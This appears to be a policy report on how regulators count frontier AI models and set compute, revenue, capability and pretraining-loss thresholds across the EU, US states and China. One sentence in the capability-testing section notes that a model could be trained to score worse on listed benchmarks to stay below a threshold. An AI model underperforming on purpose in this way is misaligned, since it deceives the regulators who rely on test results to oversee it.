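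These figures greatly overstate the number of models that people have trained. Many entries are compressed copies, which store the same parameters with fewer digits to fit on smaller computers. Others have no real users. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only derivatives with more than five downloads, because the site registers a download for any web request to a model's files. The paper *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* analyses 1.86 million models on the site as family trees, which link each fine-tuned model to its parent, and finds that the trees vary widely in size and shape. A regulator could use such trees to trace a modified model back to the company that trained the original.

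Under the EU's one-third rule, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so nearly all of these copies create no new provider. For Llama 3.1-405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost roughly $17 million at the price Epoch estimates for Llama 2-70B. Muennighoff and colleagues, who turned one of Alibaba's models into a reasoning model in 26 minutes, used about 1/47,000 of the compute that would have made them its provider. Even a modifier above the limit has to document only its own changes and new training data.

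Whether a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties can depend on whether the original developer disclosed its training compute. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, according to the law firm Freshfields. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and a customer adds 5 × 10^24. If the developer has published the total, the customer has added 8% and has no duties as a provider. If the developer hasn't published it and the customer can't estimate it, the same addition exceeds the substitute figure and the customer becomes a provider.

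The rule applies only to outsiders. The law firm Orrick notes in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that when the original developer trains its model further, it remains the same model, however much compute the extra training takes. California, by contrast, requires a frontier developer to publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide when a change is substantial. If Nesov is right that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with further training, the EU would count one model, but the developer could have to publish two reports in California, provided both versions are above 10^26 and the change is substantial.

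No survey shows how many modified models pass the one-third limit, but given the cost, probably very few do. Leaving the rest off a list hardly affects a count of base models or developers, and is no reason to change a fixed threshold. Including them would do more harm, because a rule for the top 10% of models by compute would cover about 200,000 models if its list were everything on Hugging Face.

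The omission matters more for safety. Some developers of biological models remove dangerous viral sequences from the training data. Epoch AI warns that if they then release the model openly, a user can restore the missing ability by fine-tuning it on those sequences. This could make a harmless model dangerous with far less than a third of the original compute. About a fifth of the biological models in Epoch AI's survey (253 of 1,196) are fine-tuned versions of others, and 58 of them build on a single protein model from Meta, ESM-2.

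### Models documented mainly outside English

Chinese developers release many of the world's largest open models, and Epoch AI searches for them differently from American ones. For its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch reviewed every recent release from seven companies that it knew had enough chips. ByteDance was the only Chinese company among them. Epoch briefly checked other developers that had a notable model. To find other Chinese models, it went through CompassRank and CompassArena, two leaderboards that focus on China, using Yi Lightning and Llama 3-70B as the cutoff.

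This search can find a strong Chinese model even if its developer has published nothing in English, but it can't find a model that nobody entered on a leaderboard, such as one that a bank or a telephone company trained for its own use. Companies outside the AI industry do train models of this size. Metabrain, one of the 33 on Epoch's list, is from the Saudi oil company Aramco.

Four of the 33 models are Chinese: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra, and Zhipu AI's GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus. Two Chinese video generators, Kling and Seedance, are among the 22 models that Epoch thought were probably, but not certainly, below 10^25. If both were above it, the Chinese count would rise from four to six.

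The best evidence of undercounting is that South Korea's count rose from five notable models to eight after its science ministry complained. China's count also rose, apparently without a comparable official check. China's government requires companies to register AI services, and those records might make such a check possible.

Applying Korea's correction to the four Chinese models above 10^25 would add two or three, raising the total from 33 to 35 or 36. This estimate is rough because the Korean correction concerned notable models, most of them probably much smaller, but it suggests that the undercount is modest at the EU's main threshold. The undercount is probably smaller still at 10^26, because a run of that size needs so many chips that Epoch would likely notice it.

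The gap could be much larger at 10^23 FLOP, where a developer doesn't need to be well known or have a large cluster. In July 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch had identified at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be. Together these make 327, close to the 324 that Epoch had given in May, so more than a third of the May total may have been unconfirmed. Epoch doesn't break the unconfirmed models down by language.

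A developer's duties don't depend on the language it publishes in. In the EU, a model counts as on the market once people there can get it, including by download, so an open Chinese model with no English documentation can be covered. Its developer may have to appoint a representative in the EU, unless the model qualifies for the open-source exemption. California's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention location, but the state would presumably struggle to enforce its law against a company that does no business there.

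## Collecting the data by law

Governments can order developers to report a model's training compute rather than infer it from test scores or chip counts. Most existing schemes don't require developers to report this figure. The EU does, and the United States did briefly under President Biden. New York and Illinois will ask companies mainly for names, addresses and owners, and China's public register lists products.

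| Scheme | Who reports, and when | Training compute | What the public can see | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Provider, within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP or of knowing that it will | Needed to show that the model meets the condition | A list of models, which the Commission must publish | No public figure |
| EU technical documentation | Provider of a general-purpose model, when the AI Office asks | Included | Nothing | No public figure |
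| US Executive Order 14110, revoked January 2025 | Developer with a training run above 10^26 operations, planned or under way | Above the line only | Nothing | No public figure |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer, when it deploys a new frontier model | Not required | A report on the developer's own website | No central list |
| New York, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer, every two years | Not among the listed items | A list of developers | None yet |
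| Illinois, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer, every year | Not among the listed items | A list of developers | None yet |
| China | Provider of a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people | Not in the public notice | Services and applications | 1,245 services and 955 applications by October 31, 2026 |

### Notifications to the European Commission

The EU's notification duty comes closest to producing the data that Epoch has to estimate. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure*, the notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the legal condition. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP therefore has to give the Commission the model's total training compute, or at least its own estimate. The Commission's AI Office has been receiving information from providers since 2025, according to the European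 Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. In early December 2026, neither the list nor the number of notifications appeared to be public. In September, the Commission would not say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the Commission's threat to recall models. The list could soon be long. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

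Even a list of names without compute figures would help outsiders estimate how much compute a model used. Epoch's range for GPT-4, for example, runs from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-4 appeared on the list because of its compute, the bottom of that range would rise to 10^25. The top would stay the same, so outsiders still couldn't tell whether the model had passed the American threshold. They would learn less from a model's absence, because its provider might not sell it in Europe or might have persuaded the Commission that it was harmless.

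Older models may take longer to appear on the Commission's list. According to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers have until August 2, 2027 to make models comply with the rules if they were on the market before August 2, 2025. All 33 models on Epoch's list above 10^25 FLOP came out before that date, so for the next eight months the Commission's list could be legally complete and still share no models with Epoch's.

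The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since August 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that an AI Office official said in March that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information. On August 24 the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the companies involved, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not tell Euractiv which companies had received the requests (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

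Another EU duty, which requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, gives a rough idea of how well companies comply. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries in early August and estimated that 20 more models should have had one, so about a third of the expected summaries were missing. The researchers could tell only because they had their own idea of which models existed. An official register would need a similar outside check.

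The 59 models in that count can also be compared with Epoch's data, since the Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as the sign of a general-purpose model. Epoch's count of models that may exceed 10^23 FLOP grew by about 200 between May 2025 and November 2026, more than three times as many. Some of the 200 are probably older models that Epoch added late, and others may not be general-purpose or available in Europe. One summary can also cover several models. These differences might explain the whole gap, but only the Commission has the power to find out whether they do.

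### Biden's reporting rule

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report the size of a training run, how they protected it from theft, who held the finished model's weights, and how the model had done in safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make these reports quarterly and to include training runs planned for the next six months. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

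The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second to report its location and computing power. At 40% of top speed, a cluster of that size performs 10^26 operations in 29 days. Officials could therefore have compared the reported clusters with the reported training runs and questioned any company that had a cluster but reported no runs.

A register of finished models under this rule would probably have been empty, because Grok-3, the first model that Epoch places above 10^26, came out a month after the order ended. Officials would have learned about training runs in progress, which no public database records, but nothing about GPT-4 or the other models people were using.

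### Filings in three American states

California has no central register, and the seven facts that SB 53 requires in a transparency report do not include training compute. A developer may also put these facts in a longer document, such as the system card that many companies already publish with each model. Companies can publish system cards for smaller models too, so having one doesn't show that a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

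A developer may redact trade secrets from its published documents if it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the original for five years. But it doesn't have to include its total training compute in those documents. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, so it might not apply to a false compute figure.

New York and Illinois will each have a register of companies rather than models. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires the company's names, its offices in the state, its main owners and three contacts. The Illinois General Assembly requires the same items. It isn't clear that a company that has filed for one frontier model must update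 its statement when it trains a second, since its name and address are the same.

Both states could still collect compute figures without a new law, because the statement must contain whatever information the responsible office requires. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, points out that New York's office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can also make rules. Adding one line for compute to the form would give each state a record of the largest training runs as well as a list of companies.

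According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), only a few companies and models are likely to meet the thresholds at present, so the registers will be short. The paper also notes that New York exempts accredited universities doing academic research. Smaller frontier developers don't have to file in either state.

Illinois will add an independent check in 2028, when annual audits begin. The auditor assesses whether the company substantially complies with the act, and the company publishes a summary and a redacted report, according to Clark Hill's *Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Creates New Compliance Obligations* (2026). An auditor could reasonably check the training compute of each model the company treats as exempt. But a company that wrongly believes all its models are below 10^26 operations won't hire an auditor.

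### China's register of services

China has by far the largest register. Providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file those services with the authorities, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). They file the service with the provincial internet regulator and, separately, its algorithm with the national regulator, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*. An application that only calls a model from an already filed service goes through a simpler local registration.

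| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | Not stated |
| August 2024 | 188 | Not stated |
| December 2024 | 302 | Not stated |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first three figures come from Cui (2025) in China Daily, those for 2025 from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and the latest from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration's notice also requires applications to display the name and filing number of the model they use, but it does not mention training compute. Companies may have to reveal more in the filings themselves, which are not public.

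China added 446 services to its register in 2025. The AI Index reported in June 2026 that Epoch's data included 35 notable Chinese models for the same year, so the official count was about 13 times as high. Most of the difference comes from what each source counts, rather than from gaps in Epoch's search. Several services can run on one model, and a small customer-service chatbot may have to file even if it isn't notable. The register can also miss large models, such as one a company uses only for its own research.

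The Chinese list is still useful to Epoch as a source of names. If 2% of the 1,245 services ran on separate models above 10^23 FLOP that Epoch had missed, its count of models at that size would rise by about 25. To find them, someone would have to look up each service, identify its model and estimate the model's compute.

### Registers of models and reports from cloud companies

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, goes further and argues that developers should have to register large models with the government. For setting thresholds, the most useful registry entry would give each model's total compute, the share from each stage of training, the model it was built on and its results on a few standard tests. An official could then recalculate the model's compute under California's rules or the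 EU's without asking anyone for a new estimate.

Developers would object to handing over trade secrets, which a training total can help reveal. If a rival has worked out from prices that a model has 500 billion active parameters, and the register lists a total of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the rival can use the rule of thumb to estimate that the model was trained on about 67 trillion tokens. Publishing a range, such as 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, would hide most of this information and still show which side of the threshold the model is on.

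Security is a better reason to keep some of the data off any central list. The state registers will contain little that a thief could use. A register modelled on Biden's rule would have listed the locations of the largest clusters and the measures protecting model weights, information that would interest a foreign intelligence service. Nobody needs those details to count models, so it makes sense to keep them apart from the compute figures.

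Cost matters less at the present scale. New York and Illinois will charge large frontier developers a proportional share of the cost of administering their laws. If an office costs $3 million a year and six companies split it equally, each pays $500,000. A seventh company would cut each share to about $430,000, which gives the companies that file a reason to report a competitor that doesn't.

Every scheme in the table relies on developers' own figures, which is the hardest objection to answer. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that compliance and even the meaning of "frontier" still depend partly on providers' own criteria. A developer that leaves out some reinforcement learning, or counts a multiplication and an addition as one operation, can report half the true total without making up any figures. The penalty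 for failing to file in New York and Illinois is $1,000 a day. Over a year, that comes to $365,000, or 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file. The EU can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which for the same company would be up to $15 million.

Cloud companies could provide a second source, because they know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that these companies keep records on their largest customers and help governments verify what developers report. Biden's order had already led the Commerce Department to propose, in January 2024, that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models that could help in cyberattacks.

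A cloud company can use its rental records to calculate the maximum computation a customer could have used for a training run. If a customer rents 10,000 chips that each perform up to 10^15 operations per second for 90 days, they can perform at most 7.8 × 10^25 operations, so the customer cannot have crossed 10^26 on those chips. If the maximum is above 10^26, the actual total depends on how efficiently the chips ran and how much of the time they spent on training rather than answering users' questions. The cloud company may not know either without inspecting the customer's work more closely than the customer would like.

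These reports would also miss developers that own their chips, including Google and xAI, which train some of the largest models. And a customer could split its training between cloud companies. Three runs of 4 × 10^25 operations, each at a different company, add up to 1.2 × 10^26, but each company would see only a third of the total. Cloud reporting is therefore better for checking the figures of smaller developers, which more often rent chips, than for building a complete register.

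### Why a register can't test its own threshold

A register limited to models above a compute threshold contains no data on the models below it. Suppose a register with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP holds 12 models, and four prove dangerous in tests, all of them trained with more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Another 60 models were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The register would contain the same 12 entries whether none of those 60 models were dangerous or 20 were.

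This makes the evidence lopsided. If the eight smallest registered models turn out to be harmless, an official has a case for raising the threshold, but no entry can directly support lowering it. The FRONTIER Act would write the same bias into law by granting a power to raise the threshold but not to lower it.

Models just above the threshold give some evidence about those below it. If models trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP were about as dangerous as those trained with 5 × 10^26, the danger would probably not stop at 10^26, and an official should suspect that the threshold was too high. But this is guesswork from perhaps two or three models, and it works badly for models that need little compute because of a new training method.

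California's reporting system also gives the state little chance of noticing when models behind the frontier become dangerous enough to need a law of their own. SB 53 and the Illinois act encourage frontier developers to report serious incidents with smaller foundation models but don't require it. A company whose largest model was trained with less than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier developer, so the laws don't even encourage it to report.

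### Looking below the line

The simplest remedy is to set the reporting threshold below the threshold for heavier duties. The EU has partly done this. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* describes two thresholds, at 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page shows that providers at the lower threshold must also draw up technical documentation, and the Act's annex lists the computation used for training as part of that documentation.

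The AI Office sees these files only if it asks, so it would have to request them systematically to build a dataset. Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt, but Epoch can more often work out the training compute of open models, so public lists would cover some of the models missing from the official files.

How long a lower reporting threshold helps depends on how fast training methods improve. If the states kept their duties at 10^26 FLOP but required a short report for models trained with at least 10^25, a capability that takes 10^26 today would fall below the reporting threshold after one to two years at the rates of improvement researchers have measured. Starting the reports at 10^24 would double that period.

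The extra paperwork would be modest. By Epoch's mid-2025 counts, 291 models were trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. If each took ten hours to report and check, the total would be 2,910 hours, less than two years' work for one person. Compute figures would show how many models a lower threshold would add, but officials would also need test results or incident reports to learn whether any of those models are dangerous.

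Officials could audit a sample of models instead of testing all of them. If they picked 30 of those 291 models at random and found no dangerous ones, they could be about 95% confident that the whole group contained no more than 26, or 9%. Even one dangerous model might be enough to matter, however. Testing the models with the highest benchmark scores would probably find more dangerous ones for the same effort, but officials couldn't use the result to estimate how many there were in the whole group. Both methods require a list of models to choose from, and for models below the threshold, officials would need Epoch's database or something like it.

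Outsiders can also alert officials to models that no provider has reported. According to DATUREX's *Recital 113*, which reproduces part of the AI Act's preamble, the Commission can designate a model whose provider failed to notify it, and an expert panel can alert the AI Office to others. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reported that the panel has 60 independent members and had recently met for the first time. In the same announcement, the Commission introduced a secure channel for whistleblowers, who may know how much compute was used to train a model when outside experts can only estimate it.

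## Revising the definition

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as larger training runs push more models over it each year and better methods let developers reach the same capabilities below it. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo warned that laws on frontier AI largely assumed that more advanced models would come from bigger pre-training runs, while major companies were already turning to longer reasoning at the time of use. Some governments can correct an outdated threshold much more easily than others.

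### Who can change the numbers

| Threshold | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | A delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block |
| EU, 10^23 FLOP indicator | European Commission | New guidelines |
| California, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | State legislature | A new statute, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
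| New York and Illinois, the same two figures | Each state's legislature | A new statute |
| South Korea, 10^26 FLOP | National government | An amendment to the enforcement decree |
| FRONTIER Act (not enacted), 10^26 operations | Commerce Department | A regulation, which could only raise the figure |

Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission raise or lower the 10^25 threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, to keep pace with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It does this through a delegated act, which is a rule adopted under a power in an existing law without reopening that law. The Commission first consults experts from the member states. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the change takes effect. The threshold was still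 10^25 in December 2026.

California's legislators chose a slower method when they removed the Attorney General's power to adjust SB 53's scope by regulation. Instead, the Department of Technology sends the legislature recommendations every year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal among several changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* already lists due dates up to 2039.

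California statutes usually take effect on the January 1 after they pass, so a change the department recommends now would normally apply from January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it will drop by two-thirds between the recommendation and the date the new threshold applies. The legislature can act faster with an urgency bill, but that requires a two-thirds vote in each house.

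The department's instructions don't clearly favour a higher or a lower threshold. Under California Business and Professions Code section 22757.14, "frontier model" should cover models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" should cover companies at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should cover well-resourced ones. These aims concern a company's place in the field, so they seem to favour raising the threshold as the largest runs grow. But some of Anthropic's record-setting models of 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, so the current threshold already excludes models at the frontier. No single compute threshold can include a record-setting model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and exclude a mediocre future model trained with 2 × 10^26.

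Anthropic's disclosure also came six months after the deadline for public comments. The California Department of Technology said it would review only comments submitted through its online form before June 1, 2026, so those comments can't have addressed the disclosure. The department has to assess recent evidence, so it can still use Anthropic's statement.

Under SB 53, the department must align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with the law's purposes. If Congress adopted Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25, the department would have a strong reason to recommend lowering California's threshold tenfold. The FRONTIER Act would instead give it a reason to recommend keeping 10^26, but the act would also displace most of the duties that depend on California's definition.

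### California's November recommendations

The legislature has other advisers besides the Department of Technology. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws, and the Government Operations Agency published the results on November 18. Newsom summarised the main proposals as baseline standards for "all AI companies", independent testing at every stage of training and deployment, and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. His summary gives no compute or revenue threshold for any of them.

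Taken literally, "all AI companies" would make the 10^26 threshold irrelevant to the baseline standards. Even a two-person firm that spends an afternoon fine-tuning an open model would need independent testing at every stage. Legislators probably don't intend this, so they will have to exempt small developers or scale the duties to the risk. Either way, they will again have to decide where to draw a line.

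Another proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This cap would depend on how a company uses its models, which can't be determined from training compute. A company could automate its research with a model trained on 6 × 10^25 operations, while a rival whose model was trained on ten times as many left its research to people.

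Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that governor-elect Xavier Becerra had promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

### Three rules applied to one list

The type of rule can matter more than the number it uses. The table applies three rules to six invented models. The fixed rule covers every model above 10^26 FLOP. The relative rule covers models with at least 10% of the compute of the largest run, which puts its threshold at 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The revenue rule covers models above 10^25 FLOP whose developers have annual revenue above $500 million.

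| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Developer's revenue | Fixed rule | Relative rule | Revenue rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^27 | $20 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B | 5 × 10^26 | $40 million | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
| C | 1.5 × 10^26 | $3 billion | Covered | Exempt | Covered |
| D | 8 × 10^25 | $9 billion | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| E | 3 × 10^25 | $200 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
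| F | 1.2 × 10^25 | $600 million | Exempt | Exempt | Covered |
| Models covered | | | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Four of the six models are covered by some rules but not others. Only the revenue rule excludes B, a start-up's very large model. Only the relative rule excludes C, because A is so much larger. D and F are covered only by the revenue rule.

Missing or mistaken figures also affect the rules differently. If A's developer discloses nothing, B appears to be the largest model, so the relative threshold falls to 5 × 10^25 FLOP and C and D appear to be covered. Under the other two rules, A drops out of the count, but no other model's status changes. If D actually used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the fixed rule covers it, while its status under the other two rules stays the same.

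A model's status can change without any change to the model itself. If A's developer later trains a model with 10^28 FLOP, the relative threshold rises to 10^27 and B becomes exempt. If a large company buys B's developer, the revenue rule will cover B, provided the rule counts affiliates' revenue, as SB 53 does.

### For and against a relative threshold

A relative threshold follows the frontier without a new vote, as California's legislators wanted. Based on Kumar and Manning's forecast, it should also keep the number of covered models fairly steady. It suits new dangers, provided the largest training runs produce them first.

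A threshold defined as a fraction of the largest training run works badly when the danger begins at a particular level of ability. Suppose the largest run is 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is a tenth of that, and a model needs 10^26 FLOP to guide an amateur through making a weapon. A year later, at the usual growth rate of 4.4 times a year, the threshold has risen to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for that ability has fallen threefold, to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a model can have the ability with about one-thirteenth of the threshold compute. If the threshold had stayed at 10^26 FLOP, the model would need about a third of the threshold compute.

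Supporters could reply that society adapts. By the time smaller developers can build a model that finds software flaws, the previous year's frontier models may have helped repair many of them. This is plausible for software, where a repair can take days, but much less so for biological weapons, because vaccines and stockpiles take years. The case for a relative threshold therefore depends largely on whether defences against a given danger improve faster than the ability to cause it spreads.

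A relative threshold also needs data that American states don't collect, though the European Commission should already receive it. Developers can't see their rivals' totals, so a regulator would have to collect every large developer's total confidentially and announce one number each January that would apply for the year.

The announcement could reveal a trade secret, since anyone could multiply a threshold of 2 × 10^26 by ten to find the size of the largest run. Rounding the threshold to 10^26 would hide the exact figure. The regulator could also base the threshold on the third-largest run, which would keep one company's very large model from exempting everyone else and reduce the effect of a missing figure. In the list of six models, leaving out A lowers a threshold based on the largest run by a factor of four, but one based on the third-largest by only 1.9.

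### Lower compute thresholds and rules for companies

Poor compute estimates do less harm when a lower compute threshold is combined with a revenue test, as Anthropic has proposed with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If an outside estimate puts a model at 8 × 10^25 FLOP with Epoch's best grade, there is a 37% chance that the model is actually above 10^26, but only about a 0.1% chance that it is below 10^25. Even with Epoch's worst grade, the chance of misjudging the model's status falls from 46% with a threshold of 10^26 to 16% with a threshold of 10^25. The lower threshold creates uncertainty about the status of models near 10^25, but many of those come from smaller developers, which the revenue test exempts regardless of compute.

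Revenue is easier to check than compute for publicly listed companies, because they publish audited accounts, but private companies often don't. The rule also still has the weakness that model B shows, because a company can build a powerful model before it has many customers.

A more radical change would be to stop using individual models to decide who is covered. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. They would regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful models, using a trigger such as spending on AI research and development. Much of the risk depends on how a company behaves as a whole, including how it protects its model weights and uses unreleased models.

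This approach would avoid several of the problems with counting models. A regulator wouldn't have to determine whether a reasoning model and its base model count as one or two, or whether a company's latest model used 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations. It could require reports of serious incidents with any of the company's models, including those below the current threshold. It would need a list of perhaps a dozen companies and their spending, and could largely operate without Epoch's database.

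Using spending figures would create new gaps. Public companies report total research spending, but they don't have to report AI spending separately. If a company spends $900 million on what is clearly AI research and $300 million on computers shared by its AI and advertising teams, its status under a $1 billion trigger would depend on how its accountants divide the $300 million. The rule would also miss a small company that cheaply matches last year's best model.

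Some duties would still need to distinguish between models. A large company may train hundreds of models in a year, most of them small, and writing a full safety report on each would waste time. Lawmakers could use spending to choose the companies, then use compute or test results to choose which of their models need a report. An error in a model's compute estimate could then affect whether that model needs a report, but not whether the company is regulated.

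A proposed California ballot measure would have based its scope on companies too. According to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the measure would create a commission to regulate "frontier AI companies", defined as those that do substantial AI research and development in California and meet certain scale thresholds. The location condition would give a company a reason to move its researchers to another state, even if it kept selling the same models to Californians.

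*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

### Counting users

Harm from bad medical advice or emotional dependence grows with the number of people who use a model, so a threshold based on user numbers suits these risks. The AI Act already lets the Commission consider reach when deciding whether to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission presumes a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.

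The number of users is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. A model has no outside users while its developer is testing it, and one of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased.

User figures are also hard to define. If 5,000 businesses build chatbots on one model and each chatbot has 10,000 users, the model has 5,000 users if you count businesses and up to 50 million if you count people. The developer may know only the first number. For open models, nobody has a reliable figure, because one hospital can download a model once and use it for thousands of patients. A threshold based on users would therefore be least accurate for open models, which a government can't recall.

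### Testing what models can do

A capability threshold comes closest to what lawmakers care about. A law covering models that score above 135 on Epoch's index would include both Grok-3 and DeepSeek-R1, despite the huge gap in their training compute, and exempt the much weaker Falcon-180B. Better training methods couldn't move a capable model below this threshold, as they can when the threshold is based on compute.

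But scores are estimates as well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence range of 151.5 to 158.4. If the threshold were 155, the best estimate would exempt the model, but its true score could be above the threshold. Scores can also depend on who calculates them. Anthropic's version of the index gives GPT-4o 127 points, while Epoch gives the November 2024 release of that model 129.8. The difference may come from the release tested or from the choice of benchmarks, and a law would have to specify both.

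An index averages many tests, so it can hide a specific danger. A model could be mediocre at mathematics and coding but unusually good at designing viruses, and its average would look harmless. A law aimed at biological weapons should therefore use tests of biological ability.

Timing is harder to fix because a developer can measure a model's score only after training, so a rule based on capability tests alone can't require security measures during the training run. The simplest remedy is a compute filter of the kind Heim and Koessler recommended. Regulators would use compute to decide which developers must prepare and report early, then use test results to decide which finished models are subject to the heavier duties.

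Somebody also has to run the tests, and a developer that wants to stay below the threshold can choose easy settings or train its model to do worse on the listed benchmarks. California has begun building a supply of outside testers. According to the Governor of California, one recently signed law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models, and another, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Public indices would not be enough, because they omit models that nobody outside the developer can test.

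### The dispute over pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure that a developer can take before a model is finished. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should use pretraining loss to compare their models and to help set shared safety standards. During pre-training, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of

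−ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

If a model always gives the correct token a 25% chance, its loss is ln(4), or about 1.39. At 50%, the loss is about 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it is 4 and 2 in these examples. Lower is better for both measures.

Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. This would be a voluntary limit on development, whereas a statutory threshold determines who has legal duties. A legislature could still use the same measurement for either purpose.

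A limit on loss would register progress that a compute threshold misses, because a better pre-training method lowers a developer's loss even when its compute stays the same. Pachocki's own figures suggest there has been a lot of such progress lately. OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.05 below the loss of the best current model would have lasted more than two years at the old rate but would last less than four months at the new one.

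Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He welcomed the data and called loss an excellent research tool, but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists three: loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can easily manipulate it, and a limit on it would push research towards reinforcement learning. Kaplan supported the first objection with OpenAI's own models. The table combines the models' capability scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index with the loss figures from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

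| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

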